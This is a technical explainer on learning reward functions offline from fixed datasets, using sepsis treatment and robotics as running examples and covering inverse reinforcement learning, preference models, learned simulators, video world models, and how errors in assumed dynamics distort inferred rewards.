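# Learning Rewards Offline Without an Accurate Simulator or Access to the Deployment Environment

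## What offline reward learning is and where it needs an environment

Offline reward learning means inferring a reward function from a fixed dataset, without further interaction with the environment that produced it. A reward function is a rule that scores situations and actions, so that a learning algorithm can search for behaviour with a high total score. The approach suits problems where nobody can write a convincing reward function by hand and experiments are not allowed. Intensive care is a common example, because a hospital cannot let a half-trained program try doses on patients, and survival alone captures little of what doctors are trying to achieve.

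Most methods for learning rewards were developed in settings where experiments were easy to run. They propose a reward, run the behaviour that reward would produce, compare the result with what people did or liked, and adjust the reward. With only a dataset, the behaviour cannot be run. How much this matters depends on where the calculation uses the environment, which differs between the two main kinds of evidence about what people want.

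### Sepsis treatment as a decision problem

Sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, is a good running example because hospitals record its treatment in detail. *Learning Preference-Based Objectives from Clinical Narratives for Dynamic Sepsis Treatment* (Tan, Chan and colleagues, 2026) uses 25,370 intensive-care stays from MIMIC-IV, a research database of patients at a Boston hospital, and divides each stay into four-hour steps. The *state* at each step consists of 48 variables, including blood pressure, lactate and age. The *action* is a dose of intravenous fluid and a dose of vasopressors (drugs that raise blood pressure). Each dose has five levels, so there are 25 possible actions.

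The *transition dynamics*, P(s′ | s, a), are the true probabilities of the next state s′ given the current state s and action a. Here they amount to human physiology plus whatever else happens on the ward. A *policy*, π(a | s), gives the probability of each action in each state. Clinicians have one too, although nobody has written it down. The *reward* r(s, a) is a number for each step, and the *return* of a trajectory adds these numbers up:

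return = Σₜ γᵗ r(sₜ, aₜ)

The *discount factor* γ, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. Tan and colleagues set it to 0.99. Their records cover at most 72 hours per patient, or 18 steps, so a reward at the last step still counts for about 84% as much as one at the first. Reinforcement learning is the search for a policy with the highest expected return. *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Gleave and Toyer, 2022) gives the formal version of this set-up, the Markov decision process.

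Running a policy produces a *rollout*, a sequence of states and actions. A policy's *occupancy measure* is how often it visits each state and action, averaged over many rollouts, with later visits discounted. Rollouts can take place in the *deployment environment*, the real setting where the trained agent will act, or in a *simulator*, a program, usually hand-built, that is used in its place. They can also take place in an *environment model*, an estimate of the transition dynamics learned from data.

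### Demonstrations and preferences

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) infers a reward from an expert's behaviour. *Pruning the Path to Optimal Care* (Bovenzi, Carmel and colleagues, 2024) applied it to 6,224 patients with sepsis and 4,488 with low blood pressure, all from MIMIC-IV, after grouping their measurements into 200 discrete states. The hope is to recover goals that clinicians hold but seldom state. In the paper's example, IRL might show that clinicians treating low blood pressure want to raise the pressure and also to keep fluid out of the lungs.

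IRL assumes that the expert is close to optimal, and clinicians often are not. *Offline Apprenticeship Learning for Human-Centric Environments* (2026) notes that the quality of the recorded trajectories varies a lot even among shock patients who survived. Bovenzi and colleagues fitted a reward, dropped the trajectories that departed furthest from it (half of them, in the main results), and fitted again. This removes unusual decisions, but a mistake that most clinicians share would remain and be rewarded as if it were a goal.

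Preference-based reward learning starts from people's comparisons of pairs of trajectories. Nearly all of this work uses the Bradley-Terry model, which turns a difference in reward into a probability of preference. If R(τ) is the sum of the rewards along trajectory τ, then

P(τ₁ preferred to τ₂) = exp R(τ₁) / (exp R(τ₁) + exp R(τ₂))

Two clips with equal total reward each have a 50% chance of being preferred. A lead of one unit raises the higher-scoring clip's chance to 73%, and a lead of three raises it to 95%. *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences* (2017) likens this to Elo ratings in chess, where the gap between two players' points estimates the chance that one beats the other. The formula usually omits the discount factor, which assumes the judge does not care when things happen within a clip. Fitting the reward means choosing the parameters that make the recorded choices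 most probable, which is an ordinary classification problem.

Tan and colleagues had a language model read each discharge summary and grade the patient's course from 1 to 5, instead of asking clinicians to compare patients in pairs. Any two patients with different grades could then form a pair. On a sample of 150 summaries, the model agreed with clinicians about as well as clinicians agreed with each other (weighted kappa of 0.910 against 0.917), so the labels seem reliable as readings of the summaries. But whoever writes a discharge summary already knows the outcome, and a patient who was never very ill will tend to get a good grade under almost any treatment. A related problem is that hospitals do not assign patients to clinicians at random, which is why Bovenzi and colleagues avoid judging decisions by outcomes.

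### The reward gradient in maximum-entropy IRL

The most widely used form of IRL is maximum-entropy IRL, which Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, introduced. In the notation of Zeng, Li and colleagues (2024), in *When Demonstrations Meet Generative World Models*, the objective is

max over r, min over π: E_expert[Σₜ γᵗ r(sₜ, aₜ)] − E_π[Σₜ γᵗ r(sₜ, aₜ)] − H(π)

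The outer problem is to find a reward under which the expert does better than any rival policy, and the inner problem is to find the strongest rival. The rival gets a bonus for its causal entropy, H(π), which is a discounted sum of how random the policy's choices are at each step. The bonus selects one policy when many would fit the data, and it lets the method treat an expert's lapses as random mistakes. Even with the bonus, many rewards can explain the same behaviour.

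To see what the method needs from an environment, suppose the reward is a weighted sum of features, r_θ(s, a) = θ · φ(s, a). One feature might mark steps with dangerously low blood pressure and another might mark steps on a vasopressor, with θ holding the weights. For any given θ the inner problem has a known solution:

π_θ(a | s) = exp(Q(s, a) − V(s))

Q(s, a) = r_θ(s, a) + γ E[V(s′)], with s′ drawn from P(· | s, a)

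V(s) = log Σₐ exp Q(s, a)

Q is the value of taking action a and then carrying on well, and V is a softened maximum of Q over the actions. The log-probability of an expert's action is therefore Q − V. Add these up along the expert's trajectories, with discounting, and most of the V terms cancel, because the γ E[V(s′)] inside one step's Q offsets the −V of the next step. (This takes for granted that the expert's recorded next states follow the same P that went into Q.) What remains is

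L(θ) = E_expert[Σₜ γᵗ r_θ(sₜ, aₜ)] − E[V(s₀)]

which is also the value of the max-min objective at its inner minimum. Differentiating the first part gives the features that the expert accumulated. For the second part, the derivative of V at a state is the average derivative of Q over the actions that π_θ would take there. That derivative contains the derivative of V at the next state, and so on. Unrolled to the end, it is the total of the features that π_θ itself would accumulate:

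∇L(θ) = E_expert[Σₜ γᵗ φ(sₜ, aₜ)] − E_π[Σₜ γᵗ φ(sₜ, aₜ)], with π = π_θ

The gradient is the expert's expected features minus those of the current policy. Suppose the clinicians' patients spend a discounted 3.1 steps on vasopressors and the current policy's patients would spend 5.4. The gradient for that feature is −2.3, so the update lowers its weight and the next policy uses vasopressors less. Learning stops when the two totals match.

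The first term is an average over the logged data. The second is a prediction about a policy that has never been used to treat anyone, so it requires the environment. The calculation uses P twice, first to compute Q and V, then to roll out the policy and count what occurs. Every change to θ produces a new policy, which needs new rollouts.

Ziebart and colleagues could do this exactly, because they modeled Pittsburgh taxi drivers and could take the transition dynamics from a road map. The states were some 300,000 road segments, and a left turn from a known street leads to another known street. No one has a comparable model of how a septic patient responds to treatment. In *Offline Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Jarboui and Perchet (2021) point out that both halves of the usual loop, training the policy and updating the reward, require sampling trajectories from the current policy, which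 a fixed dataset does not allow.

### Three uses of an environment

Researchers can use an environment to infer a reward, train a policy on that reward, and test the policy. Maximum-entropy IRL combines the first two uses, since each reward update includes a round of policy training. The distinction still matters because researchers may learn a reward in one environment and train a policy on it in another.

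Learning the reward from preferences over logged trajectories removes the first use. Preference learning normally requires it, because someone has to produce the trajectories that people compare, either physically or in a simulator good enough to show them. *Benchmarks and Algorithms for Offline Preference-Based Reward Learning* (Shin, Dragan and Brown, 2023) instead replayed segments from an existing dataset. The Bradley-Terry formula then sums rewards over states that actually occurred and does not include P.

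Training still depends on knowing what actions lead to, but that knowledge can come from recorded transitions instead of new rollouts. In *Preference Elicitation for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Pace, Schölkopf and colleagues (2024) derive a bound on how far the final policy can fall short of the best one. One part of the bound shrinks with the number of logged transitions and the other with the number of preference labels, so asking clinicians more questions does not reduce the first part.

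Testing a learned policy still fully depends on access to the environment. Tan and colleagues gave no patient a dose chosen by their policy. Instead, they measured how far each patient's actual doses were from the policy's recommendations and related that distance to outcomes, adjusting for six baseline measures such as age and severity. Each additional standard deviation of distance was associated with 0.84 fewer days alive and free of organ support in the first week. They rightly describe this as an association and not a causal effect, since clinicians may depart from the policy mainly when a patient is deteriorating in ways that the six measures miss.

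### Distribution shift

Training on logged data is difficult even when there is plenty of it. The data follow the clinicians' occupancy measure, and a policy that improves on the clinicians must have a different one. This mismatch between the states and actions in the data and those the new policy would visit is called distribution shift. *Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Levine, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) describes the task as answering "what if" questions about actions that nobody took. Machine-learning models are most dependable on inputs like those they trained on, so they are less dependable on these questions.

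In the sepsis work, for example, clinicians' actions clustered at low doses in both mild and severe cases. The learned policy shifted towards moderate fluid doses in severe cases, and so towards combinations with fewer examples in the data. The important property here is *coverage*, the extent to which the logged data include the states and actions that matter. Even a dataset with millions of rows can have poor coverage of the treatment that a new policy prefers.

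Optimisation makes this worse because a policy that picks the action with the highest estimated value will tend to pick one whose value is overestimated. Where data are thin, some estimates will be too high and others too low. An agent with access to the environment would try the action, get a poor result and correct the estimate. Offline, the error stays and spreads to the estimates for earlier states. Many offline methods therefore use a form of pessimism, penalising states and actions for which the environment model's predictions are uncertain.

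In IRL, these errors also affect the reward, because the second term of the gradient is an average over the current policy's rollouts. If those rollouts leave the region covered by the data, the feature totals there are guesses, and the update adjusts the reward to fit them. A reward learned from preferences avoids this feedback loop, but it is still an extrapolation for any state or dose absent from the compared trajectories.

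### Offline reinforcement learning and behaviour cloning

Offline reinforcement learning also works from a fixed dataset, but each row includes a reward, (s, a, s′, r), whereas offline reward learning has only (s, a, s′). In sepsis research, the recorded reward often follows a hand-chosen rule that gives a fixed bonus if the patient survives, an equal penalty if the patient dies, and zero at every earlier step. Offline reward learning infers the reward instead. It commonly passes the result to an offline reinforcement learning algorithm, as Tan and colleagues did, and then has that algorithm's difficulties as well as its own.

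Behaviour cloning doesn't use a reward. It trains a policy to predict the expert's action from the state, like any classifier, and needs no environment until testing. The classic objection is that errors compound, because a clone that makes a mistake ends up in a state the expert never visited, where it is more likely to make another. Levine and colleagues give the standard worst-case result. With an error rate of ε per step over H steps, the expected number of mistakes can grow as H²ε, compared with Hε if an expert could label the states that the clone itself reaches. For 18 steps and a 1% error rate, ignoring constants, that is 3.24 mistakes compared with 0.18.

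*Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (2024) qualifies this. It analyzes clones trained with logarithmic loss, the usual method, which maximizes the probability of the expert's recorded actions. If the expert's policy is among |Π| candidates and the clone is trained on n demonstrations, then with probability at least 1 − δ, the squared Hellinger distance between the clone's and the expert's trajectory distributions is at most 2 log(|Π|/δ)/n. This bound does not explicitly depend on the horizon H, although |Π| can grow with H if the policy has separate parameters for every time step. Compounding error is therefore a weaker reason to prefer reward learning than it once seemed.

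A better reason is that a clone can only repeat what is in the data, including mistakes, while a policy trained on a reward can learn to do something new. Shin and colleagues had a dataset of a simulated robot making trips between random points in a maze, and none of the recorded segments contained a full lap. They learned a reward from comparisons that favoured anticlockwise movement, and offline reinforcement learning on that reward produced a policy that circled the maze continuously.

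## Finding out what access exists: real environments, simulators and learned video models

Shin and colleagues could watch their policy circle the maze because the maze was a simulation, which they could run as often as they wanted. Nobody can run a policy that freely in a hospital or on a public road. Before choosing a method for learning a reward, it helps to find out what access there is to the deployment environment or a substitute, and how inaccurate any substitute is. The answers can differ for inferring the reward, training a policy and testing it.

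### Obstacles to real trials

Trial and error is hardest to justify where errors injure people, as in intensive care or driving. In the best-known successes of reinforcement learning, agents could practise in an accurate simulator. *Reinforcement Learning in the Real World* (Gazi, Guo and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that beat champion players of the racing game Gran Turismo after training entirely in simulation. Crashes there harmed no one, and because the agent would compete in the game itself, the simulator and the deployment environment were practically the same.

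Robots can hurt people too, but the usual obstacle is the number of trials needed. Each trial occupies a robot, and often a person who resets the scene. *WorldArena 2.0* (Jin, Li and colleagues, 2026) used 10 to 20 physical trials per condition, which gives very noisy results. Three successes in ten trials, for example, are compatible with a true success rate anywhere from 11% to 60% (a 95% interval). Telling a policy that succeeds 79% of the time from one that succeeds 85% of the time takes about 640 trials of each, by the usual statistical standards. Google DeepMind, which has a fleet of robots, was able to run more than 1,600 real trials for *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator* (Choromanski, Devin and colleagues, 2025).

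A health app can experiment more safely, but each experiment changes the user. HeartSteps, one of the cases that Gazi and colleagues review, sends people suggestions to go for a walk. If it sends too many, people get used to them or stop using the app, so it cannot explore freely. Its logs also go out of date. The first trial enrolled sedentary adults in the US Midwest, while the second and third enrolled adults with mild hypertension in the Northwest, and the technology and messages changed as well. Data from the first trial were still useful for designing the second.

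*Learning to Allocate Incentives for Incentivized Advertising via Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Zhao, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes a ByteDance system that offers app users a small bonus for watching an advertisement. Exploration costs money here because testing a new bonus level means paying it, and a generous bonus may raise what the user expects next time. In a sample of 100 users, acceptance was low at first, rose after the first accepted offer, and then fell as people tired of the offers. Earlier policies chose the bonuses in the logs, so many amounts rarely appear there. Using a worse policy is expensive even for a company with plenty of data. In a live test, switching from the best policy back to one trained without an environment model cut net profit per user by 6.56%.

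### Physics engines

A physics engine computes the next state from equations of motion, using measured or guessed masses, shapes and friction coefficients. It can simulate actions that no one has logged, which is its main advantage over models fitted to data. The main drawback is the labour it requires. According to Choromanski and colleagues, someone has to build or find a model of every object, soft objects and liquids are hard to simulate, and experts can spend months making the simulated camera images resemble real ones. Ahn, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *OffSim*, give this labour as a reason to learn the simulator from expert data instead.

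Even a carefully built simulator can poorly predict how well a real robot will perform. Jin and colleagues used six video-generating models to plan a robot's actions, both in simulators and on a real two-armed robot. TesserAct succeeded 38% of the time in the LIBERO simulator, but on the real robot it wiped a table in 30% of trials and never poured water successfully. CogVideoX succeeded only 2% of the time in LIBERO but wiped the real table in half its trials. Across the models, success in a second simulator, RoboTwin, was only weakly related to success on the real robot. Some of the mismatch is noise from the small number of trials, and the tasks also differed between platforms, so these figures do not isolate the effect of wrong physics.

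Contact is a particular problem, partly because cameras do not record force. When Jin and colleagues added touch sensing to a real robot's policy, its success at grasping a chip rose from 15% to 45%. An environment model that predicts only images also lacks touch information. In a simulated test, all three models that predicted both images and touch failed every attempt to lift a bottle, while a simpler policy with touch sensing succeeded 80% of the time.

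### Simulators fitted to logged records

When nobody can write down the equations that govern an environment, the log can serve as a simulator. Gazi and colleagues review several ways to do this, of which the k-nearest-neighbour simulator is the simplest. To simulate one step for a septic patient on a given dose, it finds the k logged cases with the most similar state and dose, picks one, and copies what happened next. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2022) built a simulator of this kind in *No More Pesky Hyperparameters*. Because each simulated state is copied from the log, long rollouts are less likely to drift into impossible states, as they often do with other learned models.

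Actions missing from the log are a harder problem. If no similar patient received a high dose of vasopressors, the nearest neighbours are patients who received something else, and a naive version would copy their outcomes as though the dose made no difference. Any rule for filling the gap is an assumption. It can be pessimistic about unfamiliar actions, or it can assume they turn out well, which encourages exploration. Zhao, Liu and colleagues used their simulator only to choose settings, such as the learning rate, for an agent that would keep learning after deployment. They argue that a rough simulator can be enough for this, whereas training a policy to transfer usually takes an accurate one. Reward learning is closer to the second case, because the learned reward also has to remain valid outside the simulator.

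A stricter approach uses each logged transition at most once. *Towards Data-Driven Offline Simulations for Online Reinforcement Learning* (Tang, Frujeri and colleagues, 2022) groups the transitions by starting state. When the simulated agent reaches a state, the simulator draws a transition from that state's group and accepts or rejects it, so that the accepted actions follow the agent's current policy. If the group is empty, the simulation stops. This method is unbiased with exact states, but in a complicated environment it may stop after a few steps because very few transitions start from the same state.

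Tang and colleagues therefore trained an encoder to group observations that behave alike. On a five-by-five grid with continuous observations, their simulation ran for a median of 16 rounds of training and had an error of 0.203 in the learning curve. Cruder versions ran for 50 rounds, but their errors were between 1.1 and 1.5. The method also requires the probabilities with which the original decision-maker chose each action. A web service can record these, but someone would have to estimate them for clinicians.

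Another weakness of many fitted simulators is that they predict the next state from the current state and action alone and assume that this relationship stays the same over time. A HeartSteps user who has ignored ten messages this week may have the same recorded state as one who has received none. Adding the history to the state solves this in principle but makes close matches in the log much rarer.

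With enough data, a parametric model can be more practical. The ByteDance model predicts whether a user will accept an offer, whether they will finish the advertisement, how much revenue it will bring, and how a few user features will change. Some of its inputs describe the current advertising request and aren't available for imagined future requests, so the researchers limit rollouts to a single step when the model uses them.

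### Video models as simulators

A video model can act as a simulator if it predicts the next images from the current ones and the robot's actions. The policy takes the predicted images as input and outputs another action, and the loop repeats. This avoids building every object by hand and uses what the model has learned from large collections of ordinary video.

Choromanski and colleagues fine-tuned Veo 2, Google's video generator, on robot data. The fine-tuned model takes the current view from four cameras and a sequence of planned robot poses, and predicts the views that should follow. They used it to test eight versions of a robot policy on five tasks, with 80 combinations of scene and instruction, and compared the results with real trials from the same starting scenes. The model ranked the policies accurately, and its predicted success rates rose and fell with the real ones but were too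 low.

The model also did fairly well on unfamiliar scenes. The researchers edited the starting images to change the background, add soft toys as distractions, or replace the object the robot had to handle, and then built matching real scenes. For the strongest policy, the model correctly predicted that new objects would hurt performance most and distractions least. The correlation between predicted and real success rates across conditions was 0.86. Comparing policies on new objects was harder because all of them did badly.

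Most failures involved contact. Small objects were difficult to simulate, and in one video the model added a new object while the gripper was handling another. Episodes lasted only eight seconds, and people had to judge whether each one had succeeded. The model was still useful for finding dangers that would be risky to look for on a real robot. When told to grab a red block quickly, the simulated robot touched a person's hand, and the researchers reproduced the unsafe behaviour with real props.

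*WorldArena* (Shang, Li and colleagues, 2026) is a broader comparison of 14 video models, although its reference is the RoboTwin simulator and not a real robot. To see whether such models could evaluate policies, the researchers trained five versions of one robot policy on different amounts of data, then ran them inside two of the models. Success rates in Ctrl-World followed the simulator's closely, and those in Cosmos-Predict 2.5 followed them less closely. Both models overestimated success, whereas Veo underestimated it.

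Video quality was weak evidence that a model was a good simulator. A combined score for video quality had a correlation of 0.825 with human judgements, but only 0.360 with success when the models were used to plan a robot's actions. Veo 3.1, a general-purpose model without robot fine-tuning, produced some of the most attractive videos but scored 0.12 for the accuracy of the arm's path, compared with 0.48 for Ctrl-World.

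Results from October and November 2026 are much better. *PrimeSim* (2026) and *DreamTrue* (2026) compare video models with physics simulators, and *ProWorld* (2026) and *Beyond Successful Robot Demonstrations* (2026) use real robots.

| Source | Reference | Sample | Correlation of success rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| *PrimeSim* | LIBERO simulator | 8 policies, 300 starting states each | 0.99 |
| *DreamTrue* | RoboTwin simulator | 24 combinations of task, policy and difficulty | 0.94 (ranks) |
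| *ProWorld* | Real robot | 12 policy–task pairs | 0.95 |
| *Beyond Successful Robot Demonstrations* | Real robot | 6 policies, 90 sessions each | 0.98 |

A high correlation does not mean that the success rates are right. A model that halved every rate would still have a correlation of 1. *GigaWorld-1* (2026) accordingly lists the ranking of policies, their success rates and their risks as separate things for a simulator to preserve. PrimeSim does well on the first two, with the right order and an average error of 2.8 percentage points. A fine-tuned version of the video model Wan 2.2 had a correlation of 0.91 on the same test but underrated the three best policies by 12 to 18 points. The line fitted to ProWorld's results is

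predicted success = 0.82 × real success + 10.5 percentage points

A policy that never succeeds would get a score of about 10%, and one that always succeeds would get about 93%. This may not matter when choosing between two policies. Maximum-entropy IRL is more sensitive to these errors because its gradient depends on absolute feature totals.

The result from *Beyond Successful Robot Demonstrations* also comes from an easier test than the others with real robots. Its model receives the policy's whole sequence of actions at the start, so the policy never has to react to a generated image. In a full simulation, a small error in one image can change the next action, and the images and actions can drift further from reality as the simulation continues.

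Learned video models often overrate weak policies, probably in large part because of their training data. Robot datasets contain mostly competent behaviour, so they include many successful grasps and few failed ones. In the *DreamTrue* tests, the baseline models showed failed grasps as successful. Adding recordings of failures to ProWorld's training data reduced the predicted score of a policy that never succeeds from about 18% to 10%. Liu, Feng and colleagues (2026) argue in *World Action Verifier* that a policy can learn mainly from good actions, but a world model must also predict the results of bad and even random ones. This is a problem for learning from demonstrations, because expert data contain few failures and the first policies produced during IRL are often poor.

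Agreement in one setting does not guarantee agreement in another. Ctrl-World tracked the simulator well in *WorldArena*, where the researchers had trained it on data from that simulator, but its correlation with real outcomes in the ProWorld tests was only 0.33. The review *Reading, Writing, Sharing, and Interacting with the World through Video* (2026) warns that a simulator tuned on familiar policies may misrank a policy that visits new states. Video models typically refine each prediction over several steps, and cutting those steps can also cause errors. *Video World Models Need Predictable Latents* (2026) reports that some models reversed the real ranking of two robot policies when limited to two steps.

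Better information about the physical state seems to help models simulate contact. *Physical Canvas* (2026) describes a model that predicts both vision and touch. Training it on state information as well raised its average correlation with real success from 0.602 to 0.885 across four tasks. In driving, some researchers don't use the video model for physics. One system in the review generates camera images with a video model and uses a conventional simulator for traffic and physics.

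Training a policy inside a video model is more demanding than evaluating a finished policy there, because a policy in training can learn to exploit the model's errors. Jin and colleagues trained policies in seven video models and tested them in the RoboTwin simulator. On a bell-pressing task, the starting policy succeeded 44% of the time. Training in the best video model raised this to 75%, compared with 87% for training directly in the simulator. On a bottle task, the corresponding figures were 55%, 71% and 79%. These are the best scores reached during training, so they somewhat overstate how well the method works. The gains carried over to a real robot, but it was still bad at the task. Policies trained in the two leading models made 25% and 30% progress on lifting a bottle, compared with 10% for the starting policy.

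### Language models as simulated people

Where the environment consists mostly of people, the counterpart to a video model is a language model that plays the user or patient. There is much less evidence on this approach. Gazi and colleagues describe agents that shop on a simulated website and diagnostic agents that question simulated patients. They also mention early work on generating health records with pretrained models, but they find little work that uses such models to guide agents deployed where data are scarce. A simulated patient may answer questions plausibly but still respond to treatment, or to a tenth reminder, very differently from a real one.

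### Classifying a case

The following questions identify which kinds of access a project has. More than one answer may apply. For example, a robotics team can have both a faulty simulator and a few days on the real robot.

1. Can a learned policy act in the deployment environment before launch, even for a final test? If not, the project has no interaction at all. The sepsis work is in this position, and its test results depend on the coverage of the records just as its training does.

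2. Is there a simulator, and how wrong is it? Start it from logged states, apply the logged actions, and compare its next states with the recorded ones. If the differences are systematic, treat it as a wrong simulator. It may still rank policies correctly, and some methods can learn from it while correcting for the mismatch.

3. If real trials are possible, how many are affordable, and what does a bad one cost? With a budget of tens or hundreds, it is usually better to check a simulator or model than to train from scratch. The trials should include some weak policies, because a model that invents successes can look accurate when every policy is good. Twenty trials per policy will reveal a large error in a predicted success rate, but they will not separate two similar policies.

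4. Does training have to rely on the log, with a live test possible only at the end? This is the logged-data-only case, and the ByteDance project is an example. Count the records near the actions a new policy is likely to prefer, and check whether they include failures. Then check whether the recorded state contains enough history to predict what people will do next, and whether anyone knows the probabilities behind the logged actions.

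## How a wrong environment model produces a wrong reward

Maximum-entropy IRL uses the transition dynamics to compute the value of each action, so an error in the environment model changes which reward best explains the expert's behaviour. This can be hard to notice because the wrong reward may fit the demonstrations perfectly.

### A made-up example

In this invented example, an expert repeatedly chooses between two routes, a detour and a crossing. The detour always earns a reward of 8. The crossing leads to a goal worth 10 with probability 0.9 and otherwise to a pit worth −20, so its average value is 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 20 = 7. The expert follows the softmax rule of maximum-entropy IRL and therefore takes the crossing e⁷/(e⁷ + e⁸) = 27% of the time.

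An analyst knows the values of the detour and the goal and wants to infer x, the reward for the pit. The expert's choices show that the crossing is worth one less than the detour, which makes it 7. If the analyst believes that the crossing succeeds with probability p, then

10p + (1 − p)x = 7, so x = (7 − 10p) / (1 − p)

With the correct p, the inferred reward for the pit is −20. If the analyst thinks the crossing is safer than it is, only a much larger penalty can explain why the expert avoids it so often. A smaller penalty is enough if the analyst thinks the crossing is more dangerous than it is. If the assumed p is below 0.7, the pit's reward has to be positive, since otherwise the expert would cross less often than observed.

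| Assumed chance of success | Inferred pit reward | Crossing rate in the assumed model | Crossing's score in reality | Crossing rate in reality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | −50 | 27% | 4 | 2% |
| 0.9 (correct) | −20 | 27% | 7 | 27% |
| 0.8 | −5 | 27% | 8.5 | 62% |
| 0.6 | +2.5 | 27% | 9.25 | 78% |

The last two columns show what happens when an agent that also follows the softmax rule uses the inferred reward in the real environment. With a pit reward of −5, an agent that always took the higher-scoring route would cross every time.

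Every reward in the table reproduces the expert's choices exactly in the model that the analyst used to infer it, so no error appears during training. A policy trained in that model would also match the expert in reality, crossing 27% of the time, because the errors in the reward and the model cancel out. They no longer cancel when someone combines the reward with more accurate dynamics. Suppose the analyst assumes 0.8, infers a penalty of 5, and later corrects the model to 0.9 without inferring the reward again. An agent trained in the corrected model falls into the pit on 6% of its trips, compared with 3% for the expert.

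Errors of this size are easy to make. In 100 recorded choices, the expert crosses about 27 times and falls into the pit on about three of those crossings. The inferred pit reward is −71 if the log contains one fall in 27 crossings, and about −10 if it contains four. Each of these counts has roughly a one-in-six chance.

The analyst here fits the expert's choices and ignores what happened after them. The feature-matching gradient given earlier also uses the outcomes, including how often the expert fell into the pit, so it produces a different wrong answer. With an assumed probability of 0.8 and the pit as the only feature with an unknown weight, it gives a penalty of about 9.3. The resulting policy crosses 13% of the time in the model and 52% of the time in reality. In this case, the mismatch between the model's 13% and the expert's 27% is a warning sign.

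### Rewards that behaviour cannot tell apart

The analyst had only one unknown number to find. Real projects have many more, so many rewards explain the behaviour equally well even when the environment model is perfect. Skalse and Abate (2023), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, describe how rewards can differ without changing how policies rank. They let the reward R(s, a, s′) depend on the next state s′ as well as the current state and action.

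*Potential shaping* moves reward between time steps. Pick any function Φ that gives each state a number, and set

R₂(s, a, s′) = R₁(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Shaping adds γΦ(s′) to the reward when the agent arrives in a state and subtracts Φ(s′) when it leaves one step later, so the two terms cancel after discounting. In sepsis treatment, for example, the reward could include a bonus when blood pressure recovers and an equivalent penalty at the next step without changing the best treatment. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) shows that with fixed transition dynamics, an expert's behaviour identifies the reward only up to shaping, so more or richer demonstrations cannot settle which version is right. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) extends this result to continuous states and actions, and adds that behaviour gives no information about the reward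 where the probability of a visit is zero.

*S′-redistribution* moves reward between the possible outcomes of a single action. Two rewards differ in this way if they have the same average over next states, for every state and action:

E[R₁(s, a, s′)] = E[R₂(s, a, s′)], with s′ drawn from P(· | s, a)

In the example, with a 90% success rate, rewards of 10 for the goal and −20 for the pit give the crossing an expected value of 7. Rewards of 7 for each, or 5 for the goal and 25 for the pit, give the same value. If all these rewards are unknown, watching the expert cannot reveal which pair is right. But the three pairs are equivalent only at a 90% success rate. At 80%, they make the crossing worth 4, 7 and 9 respectively.

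Multiplying a reward by a positive constant also leaves the ranking of policies unchanged. Skalse and Abate prove that two rewards put all policies in the same order exactly when some combination of shaping, S′-redistribution and positive scaling turns one into the other. If the expert is softmax and the dynamics are correct, every reward that fits the behaviour exactly also ranks all policies correctly, so it does not matter which one the algorithm finds. An analyst who assumes that the expert always acts optimally loses this guarantee, because two rewards can have the same best policy but rank the other policies differently.

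### The STARC distance

Comparing two rewards number by number is a poor way to measure how far apart they are. Doubling a reward changes every number but no ranking, while two tiny rewards with opposite signs are numerically close and disagree about everything. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, use the STARC distance instead. The calculation has three steps:

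1. For each reward, consider all the versions that potential shaping and S′-redistribution can produce, and take the one with the smallest sum of squares.
2. Scale it to length 1, unless it is zero everywhere.
3. Take half the straight-line distance between the two results.

A distance of 0 means that the rewards rank all policies in the same order, and 1 means that they rank them in opposite orders. A reward that gives every policy the same value is 0.5 away from any reward that does not. Skalse and Abate describe 0.5 as nearly orthogonal, but by their formula it corresponds to an angle of 60 degrees, and orthogonal rewards are 0.71 apart. A distance of 0.5 is still a large error. A small STARC distance guarantees that optimising one reward loses little value under the other, and a large one means that some choice of policy would lose a lot.

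The distance depends on the dynamics and the discount factor. The crossing example has only two routes to rank, so unless they tie, the distance between the true reward and an inferred one is either 0 or 1. In the real environment, a pit penalty of 50 gives a distance of 0 because the detour still ranks higher, while a penalty of 5 gives a distance of 1 because it reverses the ranking.

### Why no error is small enough

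Skalse and Abate prove that a small error in the assumed dynamics does not guarantee a small error in the inferred reward. If the analyst's assumed dynamics differ at all from the true dynamics under which the expert acts, even for one action in one state, the inferred reward is not guaranteed to be within any STARC distance below 0.5 of the true one. This holds for every assumption about the expert under which S′-redistribution leaves behaviour unchanged. Such assumptions include perfect optimality, both common softmax models and almost any sensible alternative, since redistribution does not change the expected return of any policy.

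In the crossing example, suppose the analyst estimates a success rate of 0.89 instead of 0.9, and the rewards for both the goal and the pit are unknown. Let R† be an extra reward that is 11 at the goal and −89 in the pit. In the analyst's model its average is 0.89 × 11 − 0.11 × 89 = 0, so adding it to any reward changes nothing that the analyst could check. In reality its average is 0.9 × 11 − 0.1 × 89 = 1. A reward of 7 for both outcomes fits the expert's behaviour. Adding R† twice gives 29 for the goal and −171 for the pit, which fits the behaviour just as well but raises the value of the real crossing from 7 to 9, so the crossing now beats the detour.

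A better estimate doesn't remove the problem. With an estimate of 0.899, rewards of 209 and −1,791 still cause it. The general proof relies on the fact that a reward like R† can be constructed at any state and action where the model's dynamics differ from the real ones. Taken alone, R† and −R† look identical in the analyst's model because both average zero there, but under the real dynamics their averages have opposite signs.

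The figure of 0.5 comes from evaluating the reward in the analyst's model instead of in reality. Some pair of opposite rewards would lead the expert to behave identically under the true dynamics, so the analyst would infer the same reward in both cases. Because the two opposite rewards are 1 apart, the inferred reward must be at least 0.5 from at least one of them.

This failure differs from the one in the table, where the analyst had one unknown and got a single wrong answer. Here the analyst has a family of answers, some of them terrible in reality, and can't tell from the demonstrations or the model which to avoid.

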